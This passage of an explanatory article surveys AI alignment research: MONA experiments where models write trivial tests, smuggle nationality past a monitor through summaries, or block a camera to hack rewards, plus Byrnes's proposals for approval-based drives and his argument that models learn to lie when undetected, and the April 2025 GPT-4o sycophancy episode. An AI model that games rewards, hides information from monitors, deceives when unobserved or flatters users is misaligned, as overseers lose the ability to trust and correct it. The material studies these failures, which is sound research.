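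After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model saw in training.

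A rater's slight preference for thorough tests can produce this difference. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the rater gives trivial tests 0.8 and thorough ones 0.9, and the model's program passes all the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. The trivial tests then earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, and the thorough ones earn 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the rating, which contributes 0.08 for trivial tests and 0.09 for thorough ones, so it favours the thorough tests.

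If the rater had scored both sets of tests equally, MONA would have had no reason to prefer the thorough one. When Filan raised this problem in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner replied that the rater had been told to judge correctness but probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA model did not write trivial ones. He considered this realistic, since a person who can't judge tests perfectly would still find ten copies of the same test odd. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MONA works when the overseer can't distinguish the hack from honest work at all, because the overseer must rate the hack's first step at least slightly below the honest alternative.

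The loan environment tested whether a model would get around a monitor. The model first summarised a loan application, and another copy of Gemini penalised the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. A model that didn't use nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a higher average would be evidence that it had used nationality.

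In a comparison with five runs per method, MONA scored roughly 0.4, the best score possible without nationality. Ordinary training produced scores well above that, even though the monitor hardly ever flagged anything. The ordinarily trained model had learned to pass information about nationality through summaries that did not mention it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model then did much worse, while the MONA model's performance did not change.

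The reward for accurate decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal, even without the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, the results were much the same. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, with a small deduction for every move. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. The true reward subtracted a point for the second box, so this hack earned 2 points of proxy reward and 0 of true reward, before deductions for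 moves.

Here the researchers could vary both the horizon and the accuracy of the approval. To produce the approval, they calculated how well an agent that followed the designers' intentions would do from each position, then added random errors. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Noisier approval made it less competent, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it do well without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

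These results agree with the theory, but the researchers chose environments where hacking was likely to appear. They also built an auction in which two agents bid against each other repeatedly. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Instead, the agents tried several ways of colluding, never settled on one, and ended up bidding as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect the training setup was at fault, but the experiment still gave no evidence that MONA helps when several agents could cooperate on a hack.

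### When approval contains the result

An overseer can improve its forecasts by letting the task continue and seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. For each summary, a copy of the model that was no longer being trained made the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Reward hacking returned, even though training was still myopic. The frozen model responded to subtle differences in how a summary described an applicant. Summaries that pushed it towards the rewarded decision got higher approval, so the model being trained learned to write them, and the final decisions again depended on nationality. Training no longer rewarded the model for helping itself in later steps, but it did reward influencing the frozen model in the same way. Approval now measured whether a summary led to the rewarded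 decision, and nobody had judged whether the summary itself was good.

The case also shows the theorem's limit. The reward for the frozen model's decision arrived as approval for the current step, and the agent does have a control incentive within that step. Removing later rewards from the objective achieves little if the designers put the same rewards back into r_A.

Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

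| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecasts whether the step would help the overseer to finish the task | The agent cannot learn plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may overrate the step |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
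| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Has the AI finish the task in reality and scores the result | Training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that in many cases the right form of approval is the overseer's own forecast of how useful a step will be, assuming the agent continues. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing it, so the overseer can approve of steps that she would not have thought of. Shah would also let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this prevents many simple mistakes and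 seems safe.

MONA is easy to confuse with *process-based* reward, also called process supervision, which scores the steps of a solution, whereas *outcome-based* reward scores only the final result. Ordinary training in the programming and loan environments used process-based reward, since the model received a score for its tests or its summary as well as for the final answer. The model still hacked the reward, because training optimised the sum of the scores and so taught it steps that look good and also set up a high reward later. Lindner told Filan that some researchers originally used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does, but that the term now usually means scoring each step and optimising the sum.

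Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* in 2020 as a defence against wireheading. The overseer gives feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent carries out, so corrupting the feedback does not specifically favour the action that corrupted it. MONA instead scores the action the agent takes, and stops later rewards from counting towards it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the two methods similar in aim, since both use something other than the agent's future reward to guide its effect on the future, but say decoupled approval relies on stronger assumptions.

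### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a calculation of what the designers wanted, but no real overseer has such a calculation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when a learned model supplies the approval instead.

Heath first took the original comparison from data the MONA team had released, without repeating the training. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

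He then trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted the probability that an action would lead to intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. He used the difference between the two as the approval. With the best version, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
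|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes some skill, and an agent that usually fails to push in one box may not have learned how to hack. Heath trained his agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Heath notes that with more training, the agent might have learned the intended behaviour, or it might have discovered errors in the classifiers and started to hack. He adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

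His approval signal also depended on examples already labelled as hacking. That is a reasonable start, but it gives up what makes MONA attractive, which is that the overseer doesn't need to be able to recognise a hack. A closer test would train the approval model only on people's opinions of how useful each action looked.

Evidence from realistic tasks would be more informative than further work on the grid. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that realistic demonstrations were the follow-up he most wanted. His team had tried more complex environments, but at the time multi-step reinforcement learning was difficult to get working on language models at all. He expected this to have become much easier. In the comments on their post, the researchers said the core team had moved on to other projects and they would like others to continue this work.

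### What MONA gives up

MONA offers no protection against single-step hacks, including sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Lindner described RLHF as "kind of MONA already", because it usually optimises a single response. A flattering response can earn approval without any preparation in earlier steps. Similarly, models in the programming experiment sometimes wrote good tests and then a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers used the penalty on long programs to discourage this.

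A remedy for sycophancy that Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 conflicts with MONA. They suggested showing overseers a simulation of the consequences of the AI's advice before they rate it. A client who sees the project fail in the simulation will be less impressed by a cheerful status report. But this makes approval depend on outcomes, which is how hacking returned in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and improve the overseer's judgement in other ways, such as AI assistance.

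MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would not have approved of it, so the researchers think an agent trained with MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn.

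Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that this was a good example. Lee thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators began to understand it once they had seen it. An amateur would probably have rejected the move, but a top professional in 2016 might not have. People only understood some other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, after seeing the next ten or so moves. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He was optimistic about how well this would work in research, where he often recognises good proposals that he would not have come up with himself.

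The loss matters less when the reward is unreliable. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when an agent on a software project finds a surprising way to get a high score, the method may be a real improvement or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In the programming experiment, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs.

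Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought had limited consequences. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. METR's observations of o3 seem to strengthen the case for using MONA sooner. A model that changes the scoring code gains nothing until the scorer runs, so if each command counts as a step, this is the kind of multi-step hack MONA is designed to prevent. MONA does nothing about it, however, if the whole programming session counts as one step.

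### How long a step should be

The step size therefore determines which hacks MONA can prevent. Lindner's rule is to use the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people could not recover. For example, an overseer might stop a research agent after an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more opportunity to hide something.

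Designers can also lengthen the horizon without changing the step. Training then counts the immediate rewards from a fixed number of steps, plus the overseer's approval of the situation that follows. In a modified version of the camera grid, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to hack. Designers can use this only if they know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and in a real environment they won't. For a system far more capable than its overseers, a safe step might be so short that the agent is of little use.

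### Myopic training and long-term plans

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training. In an example that Filan recounts, an AI is writing a book, and an overseer rates the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The overseer approves the paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. The approval therefore rewards the first step of a hack that has so far happened only in the overseer's imagination.

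Lindner accepted that a policy with harmful long-term plans could get the highest possible score under myopic training. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of such a plan would usually look strange to the overseer and score worse than ordinary ones. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story in which an AI that designs chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer predicts he will enjoy it and approve of it later, so he approves now, and each more intoxicating version scores higher than the last. Lindner had no argument that ruled this out. He thought the outcome had influenced the approval, as it does when designers use a simulator.

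Filan concluded that the dangerous overseers are those who know enough to correctly predict a good-looking result but not enough to see what produces it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of the strange step, and one who understands how the reward will come about will reject it. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to have only this partial knowledge, though he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan thought it could also happen when an AI hands a task to another program or a company, because the overseer may know what the other party is trying to achieve but not how it will do it.

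Ngo also questioned whether myopic training produces a model that thinks myopically. Language models learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because people planned the writing they learned from. An agent trained with MONA could likewise have long-term goals that its training did not reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might reason about its situation and choose a step that commits it to pursuing those goals later.

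The camera grid provides some evidence on this point. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. That agent hacked openly during training, so the overseer could give every attempt low approval. MONA would have nothing to correct in an agent that behaved well throughout training and pursued its own goals later.

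## Approval as a built-in motive, and whether it survives great power

MONA restricts which rewards count towards each step. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, instead asks what motives an AI should have. He wants to know what makes people tend to be nice to their friends and family, because developers might be able to build something like it into future AIs. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, the innate drive to be thought well of.

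He has in mind *brain-like AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that invents technologies and carries out complex projects using learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem learns from experience, much like an artificial neural network, and a mostly innate steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI safety, that a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. But approval is harder to turn into a reward than food, because the brain has to work out another person's opinion from faces, words and memories, whereas the body can measure an empty stomach.

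### A reward for being thought well of

Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. In Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), someone with this drive finds it rewarding when the other person, Zoe, seems to feel good, and unpleasant when she seems to feel bad. He comes to want Zoe to like him and what he is doing. The reaction then generalises to situations where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day in most people.

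He traces several familiar motives to this drive. People seek credit, avoid blame and pursue status because they want real people to be pleased. They take pride in following those people's norms when nobody is watching because they imagine them approving. They also shun and punish those who break the norms, which is another way to side with what their friends and idols admire.

Pride may even explain patience. Byrnes thinks that when someone saves money for three months to buy a car, the reward starts immediately, because the saver is proud of the plan and tells his friends about it, or at least imagines telling them. If that is right, the drive works partly like MONA's overseer, rewarding an early step for its promise instead of waiting for the result.

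The drive also affects which goals people want to have. In the standard theory, an agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep that goal, since keeping it makes a cure more likely, so it resists any change to its goals. People, by contrast, can crave sweets and wish they didn't, and they often welcome a change in their own values. Byrnes's explanation is that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols, and those desires can change. An AI with the same drive might therefore let people correct its goals.

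All this rests on Byrnes's hypothesis that a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the reward. Byrnes says that researchers haven't worked out all the details of how this happens in humans.

### Sympathy without approval

A related drive, *Sympathy Reward*, makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels pleasure and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes Approval Reward as the same mechanism in the special case where the friend is thinking about you.

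The two drives would push a very capable AI in different directions. Sympathy Reward produces, roughly, the consequentialist objective of increasing people's pleasure and reducing their displeasure. An AI with only that objective might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, and it would have the usual reasons to gather power first. Approval Reward pushes against this. People dislike the idea, so an AI that took pride in respecting their preferences would have a reason to reject the plan even though it would increase their pleasure.

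Byrnes wants both drives in an AI, but he would leave out their hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Either drive can also attach to the wrong things. An AI that doesn't respond to people as people might care about them as little as most people care about bacteria, and one that responds that way to objects too might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

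### Punishing lies and punishing detection

A designer might hope to get the same result more simply, by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot obeys the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want someone to notice it obeying, so it could still break the rules in private. If the designer pressed the button openly, the robot would want the button pressed and would eventually try to take control of it.

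The button is what he calls a "behaviorist" reward, one that depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the research literature are of this kind. In RLHF, for example, the reward model scores the text the language model produces. Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that such a reward can punish only the lies that someone detects.

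Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project assistant gets 2 points for a lie that works, loses 10 for a lie the overseer detects, and gets none for telling the truth.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Average reward for lying | Reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer checks the test logs | 90% | −8.8 | 0 |
| There are no logs to check | 1% | +1.88 | 0 |

The highest-scoring policy is to tell the truth when there are logs and lie when there are none. With these rewards, lying scores higher than telling the truth whenever the chance of detection is below one in six. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to about 0.2%, but no penalty lowers it to zero.

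Developers could set traps, giving the assistant seemingly safe opportunities to lie and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doesn't expect it to make an AI honest. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner won't wait for the police, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to be free. Byrnes also considers training a classifier on many labelled examples of good and bad conduct, but an AI that can fool the people who wrote the labels can probably fool the classifier too. He rules out MONA mainly because he expects it to make an AI less capable.

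A reward could instead depend on what the agent is thinking. Suppose the assistant also loses 3 points whenever it settles on a plan that it understands to be a lie. Lying when there are no logs then averages −1.12, so telling the truth is the better choice. The chance of detection is the same, but the new deduction applies whether or not the lie is detected. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works this way in people. Friends and idols can't read a person's mind, but the part of the brain that issues the reward has some access to the person's thoughts.

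Basing a reward on an AI's thoughts doesn't necessarily make the AI easier to align. Curiosity also rewards something internal, and Byrnes says it makes an AI harder to align. A reward based on thoughts can also misclassify them. If the assistant thinks of a false report as "an optimistic summary", the deduction may not apply, and training will favour that way of thinking. Christiano's internal approval-direction had the same weakness. A thought-based reward is an improvement only if the agent finds it harder to disguise a plan from its own reward than from its overseer.

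### Alex and the plan to trick Hugh

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives an everyday example of such a reward. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and has come to take pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he is sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is more honest than he really is.

Alex has to think about the plan before he can carry it out, and doing so makes him imagine Hugh's reaction. He imagines Hugh being appalled, which feels bad immediately, while the praise is still in the future, so he drops the plan. This parallels Demski's approval-directed solution to the hard problem of wireheading, because the judge is Hugh as he is before anyone has deceived him. Byrnes takes the example to show that the solution is compatible with powerful general intelligence, since human brains already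 use it.

He doesn't claim that imagining Hugh's disapproval always stops Alex, who may go ahead if other motives outweigh the bad feeling. Alex also reacts to his own belief about Hugh, which may be wrong. If Alex believed that Hugh secretly admired a clever trick, he would feel proud of the plan. The imagined Hugh is a learned stand-in for the real one and has the same weaknesses as any other.

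In the AI version, Alex is the AI, Hugh is its overseer, and honesty stands for a wider set of traits such as loyalty, obedience and integrity. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for making AGI safe and that the post did not offer one. He studies people for ideas about mechanisms, as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds and then built a plane that did not look like a bird. He reasons that if a few people sometimes act from this kind of pride, a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how.

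### Two routes to a virtue

An overseer would want the AI to take pride in honesty itself, not in a reputation for it. Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of a trait, with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the *person-first* route, Bob admires people who think wine is wonderful. He finds it rewarding to please them by talking about wine, and he can get a similar reward when he is alone by imagining their reaction. On the *desire-first* route, Bob already loves drinking wine. When he meets other enthusiasts, their talk excites him, so he starts to admire them and then feels proud to be the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes thinks some other cross-talk between Bob's own enjoyment and his thoughts about other people may also contribute, but is unsure how it works. He hopes it doesn't depend on a false belief that everyone shares Bob's tastes,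 because a very intelligent AI would soon correct that belief.

The person-first route has a safety advantage in that programmers could choose whom the AI admires, but they would have little control over how it wins that person's approval. Suppose Hugh has praised ten of the AI's answers because they seemed honest to him, but two were misleading in ways he missed. "Seem honest" fits all ten cases, two more than "be honest" does. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because it predicts how Hugh will react in the next few seconds. Byrnes therefore expects this route to produce an AI that has something like an ordinary drive for status and will lie and cheat for approval. Programmers could try to stop the learning after the AI becomes honest and before it learns to deceive, but he doubts that honesty would come first.

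He prefers the desire-first route, which starts from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Neither is a safeguard by itself, since any goal-directed agent has reasons to avoid confusion. But he believes that in some people, including himself, they grow into a pride in being scrupulously honest and clear with others. He admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. The evidence is mostly introspection, and he concedes that nobody who knew about AI but not humans would propose such a convoluted way to make a machine honest.

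### What an AI would need

To build these drives into an AI, Byrnes thinks developers would need three ingredients.

| Ingredient | Byrnes's best idea | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward can recognise | Let the AI watch many videos of people, then find and label the concepts it has formed | Nobody has a full working model of human emotions and moods |
| A habit of applying those concepts to people | Detect faces and speech, and make it rewarding to pay attention to people | The detectors must pick out people and not, say, dolls |
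| Rewards that fire in response to those thoughts | Use videos for Sympathy Reward and live conversation for Approval Reward | Praise in conversation can also teach flattery |

The other way to supply the first ingredient is to give the AI human-like emotions of its own and let it recognise them in others. Byrnes leans towards labelling, but he wonders whether the desire-first route works only in an AI that feels such emotions itself. He offers these ideas for the other two ingredients because he cannot think of any others. Even with all three ingredients, an AI would not grow up with a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might not produce the same character.

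Byrnes proposes this for an emergency. He assumes someone already has a powerful brain-like AGI that behaves like a ruthless sociopath, other groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to pause development have failed. In that case he favours a truth-seeking and rather disagreeable AI that studies the situation and tells people what it finds, whether or not they like it. "I hate it and expect it to fail," he writes, but the other options seem worse to him. The proposal is far from a finished plan, which would need to list its assumptions and a way to test each one. He told a commenter on *6 reasons* that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in an AGI at all, though he had no proof that it couldn't. He plans next to compare personality research with his belief that people differ in character largely because their innate drives differ in strength.

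### Language models that learned from people

Today's language models already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes attributes this to their training on text written by people who have the drive. A model that imitates those people will often be polite, defer to others and follow norms. He doesn't expect an AI that gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning to inherit the drive this way. Its programmers would have to write Approval Reward into the reward function, and they don't yet know how.

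Many people take language models' behaviour as a hopeful sign. Pessimists reply that it is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes declines to take a side ("Beats me") because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), he repeated that the brain's learning algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful.

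One commenter on *6 reasons* expected future AI to be no more frightening than language models, because companies want products that are reliable and easy to steer. Byrnes replied that a system planning to take control would also behave well until it could succeed. He added that imitating people cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so greater abilities would have to come from searching for whatever achieves the goal. Language models' later successes in mathematics don't show whether he was right about imitation, because developers also trained those models with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

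The balance between human text and reinforcement learning in a model's training matters for the dispute over brittleness. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that RLHF has been fairly harmless because it adds little ability and changes the model only slightly. It also resembles MONA, which limits the incentive to plan for power. Training with verifiable rewards worries him more, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated. He thinks good behaviour comes from the human text and that further reinforcement learning gradually dilutes it. On this account, the approval-like behaviour is real but may not last, and it fades faster the more a model's training rewards results. Experiments on whether training teaches models to side with their grader test this more directly.

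### When nobody can catch the agent

Even a genuine drive for approval might restrain only agents weak enough to fear exposure. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time, and presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist in his own head.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The argument has three premises:

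1. This picture is what keeps him honest.
2. It comes to mind only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible.
3. A superintelligent AI would find lies for which getting caught is not plausible at all.

Nothing would therefore keep such an AI honest. On this view, approval makes people cooperate when they have similar amounts of power and can shame one another, but it does not protect people from something far more powerful. An AI that craved admiration could be even worse, since it might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

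The third premise is hard to deny for a system much more capable than anyone who might check on it. A commenter suggested making AIs strongly averse to risk, so they would prefer a modest, certain payment from people to a gamble on taking over. In the example of the assistant and the logs, risk aversion works like a larger penalty. It makes a small chance of detection matter more but has no effect once the chance is zero. Byrnes objects that an AI free to act in the world could take what it wants without risk, and that a ruthless AI that only fears getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

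The second premise is doubtful in the short run, because feelings can lag behind beliefs. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though he knows the spider cannot get out. An AI might likewise feel uneasy about a lie that nobody could discover. But this unease would probably fade if the AI told many such lies and nothing happened.

Byrnes's reply mostly addresses the first premise. He notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet it hardly bothers him to disagree with someone in public if he is confident he is right, even when he knows the person will be annoyed and think less of him. If he feared disapproval, the disagreement should worry him more than the lie. He concludes that he is afraid of failing to be honest and correct, which are part of how he sees himself, and that the thought of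 getting caught is secondary.

Pride of this kind doesn't need a real audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they have no reason to brainwash the cartoon character, since it doesn't exist. In the comments on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes adds that some people act on their principles even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it, which is hard to explain as a plan for winning approval later. Another commenter suggested a simpler reason for Alex to be honest: Hugh would turn against Alex if he learned the truth. That may well explain much ordinary honesty, but it doesn't explain why someone would be honest when he expects to lose his friends for it.

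An imaginary judge has a different weakness, because the person who imagines him can change him. Byrnes's pessimist mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can praise them, and the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon. A commenter on *6 reasons* described a more serious case, in which they deliberately replaced their imagined observer with a fictional character they chose, and soon felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit, which had almost never happened before. This is only one person's account, but an AI that can edit its own thinking might find such a change much easier. Whether it would want to make the change depends on whether its current judge disapproves of being replaced.

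The pessimist's last argument is that pride needs occasional real approval and real exposure. People's thinking and behaviour can deteriorate in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is not much evidence, and Byrnes grants that his power was not absolute. Every human ruler has depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, so history can't show whether pride would survive in a ruler who needed no one's cooperation.

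Power also distorts the approval a ruler receives, because he can surround himself with admirers and his subordinates want to please someone important. His pride may therefore mislead him because that approval has become worthless, even if he is as sensitive to it as ever. Ordinary institutions cope with this partly through numbers. Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people have an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce norms, which gives them a realistic chance of controlling the rest. Nobody would be in a position to control a single superintelligent AI this way.

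The optimist suggests finding out why people need this contact, in case the need depends on something designers could adjust in an AI. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives do survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of setup. He has in mind the kind of pride that the desire-first route might produce. The argument for collapse therefore doesn't hold in general, because its first premise isn't true of everyone. It still applies to any AI that has learned only to seem honest, and Byrnes expects developers to get such an AI if they take the more obvious route.

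### Whether to keep correcting the AI's reactions

The pessimist believes the need for real contact has a deep cause, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose people, or a system they have built, label examples as honest or dishonest, and these labels shape the AI's gut reactions. The designers must decide whether to keep updating those reactions as new labels arrive.

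If training on the labels continues, Goodhart's law applies. The AI will eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. For example, if an assistant can write reports too subtle for anyone to check, some of its dishonest reports will be labeled "honest", and training will shift its reactions to match those labels.

If they stop, the AI's reactions stay the same while its understanding changes. Suppose the assistant learned to dislike false statements in its messages to clients. Years later, it deals mostly with other AIs by exchanging data that contain no statements, so it can mislead them without triggering the old reaction. The same problem affects the plan to find and label emotion concepts inside an AI, because the concepts may change after the programmers label them.

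Continuing to update the imagined Hugh maintains the real contact that the pessimist thinks pride needs, but a powerful AI could then influence the people who supply the labels. Stopping the updates prevents this, but it also leaves no way to correct the imagined Hugh if he was wrong from the start. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values. Fixing a value such as "torture is bad" rules out some moral growth and may make the system brittle, but if designers fix nothing, they cannot predict what the system will want after great changes in technology and understanding.

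He finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, and he once took this as a sign that no good solution exists. He now thinks he was wrong, because human societies would face the same dilemmas without AI. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep updating and leave values open to change, as people do, and trust the AI to use foresight to protect the values it cares about. An AI that only gives advice would also postpone some of the difficulty, because it would start work before the new technologies exist. But thinking hard about philosophy could change its concepts even if the outside world stayed the same.

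### Goals about outcomes against virtues

Trusting the AI to protect its values assumes that the better ones will continue to guide its behavior. Byrnes wants an AI that cares about outcomes as well as virtues, because one indifferent to the future would not work on the right problems. The worry is that its goals about outcomes will gradually override its virtues. AI safety researchers call a related problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers forbid one way of reaching a goal, a capable agent looks for the most similar way that they haven't forbidden.

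In Byrnes's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, and it also wants to respect society's norms. It cannot pursue the first goal openly, because people would object. But it might shift the norms gradually, perhaps without intending to, until people accept the result, and no single step would have to break a norm. If each step stretches what people will accept by 1%, and they judge each step by the norms the previous one left, a hundred steps stretch it by a factor of about 2.7.

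The optimist replies that this assumes an AI with these virtues would be stupid and short-sighted. An AI that cares about respecting people can also look ahead, notice that its actions are slowly changing their judgement, and object to the whole pattern. The pessimist points out that human culture drifts in the same way, with hardly any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single superintelligent AI could plan. This reply is reasonable, but it requires the AI to see the drift as a violation. An AI that is proud only of keeping to whatever norms people hold at the time would have no reason to stop, even if it foresaw the drift.

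The optimist also argues that some balance must exist. If the Sympathy Reward is very weak, the concern for pleasure does nothing, and if it is very strong, that concern overrides everything else, so some strength in between should have an important effect without taking over. Byrnes's pessimist accepts this but notes that the argument isn't conclusive, and nobody knows the right strength. The useful range could be very narrow, and it could shift as the AI becomes more capable, so that a balance that held during testing fails later. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could well make the plan fail in practice.

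In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe, because its refusals only have to hold in the dangerous situations it meets. If he is right, much of Byrnes's imitation of human drives is unnecessary. But Carlsmith concedes that this argument does not fully answer the worry about the nearest unblocked strategy when an AI has at least some long-term goals about outcomes, and Byrnes's preferred AI would have such goals.

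## What language models learn when human approval is the reward

Byrnes's arguments concern a kind of AI that nobody has built, but language models already learn from human approval. Researchers have looked at whether this leads them to flatter users, persuade raters that wrong answers are right, or treat some users worse than others. Flattery has also caused problems in a product that about 500 million people were using each week.

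### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

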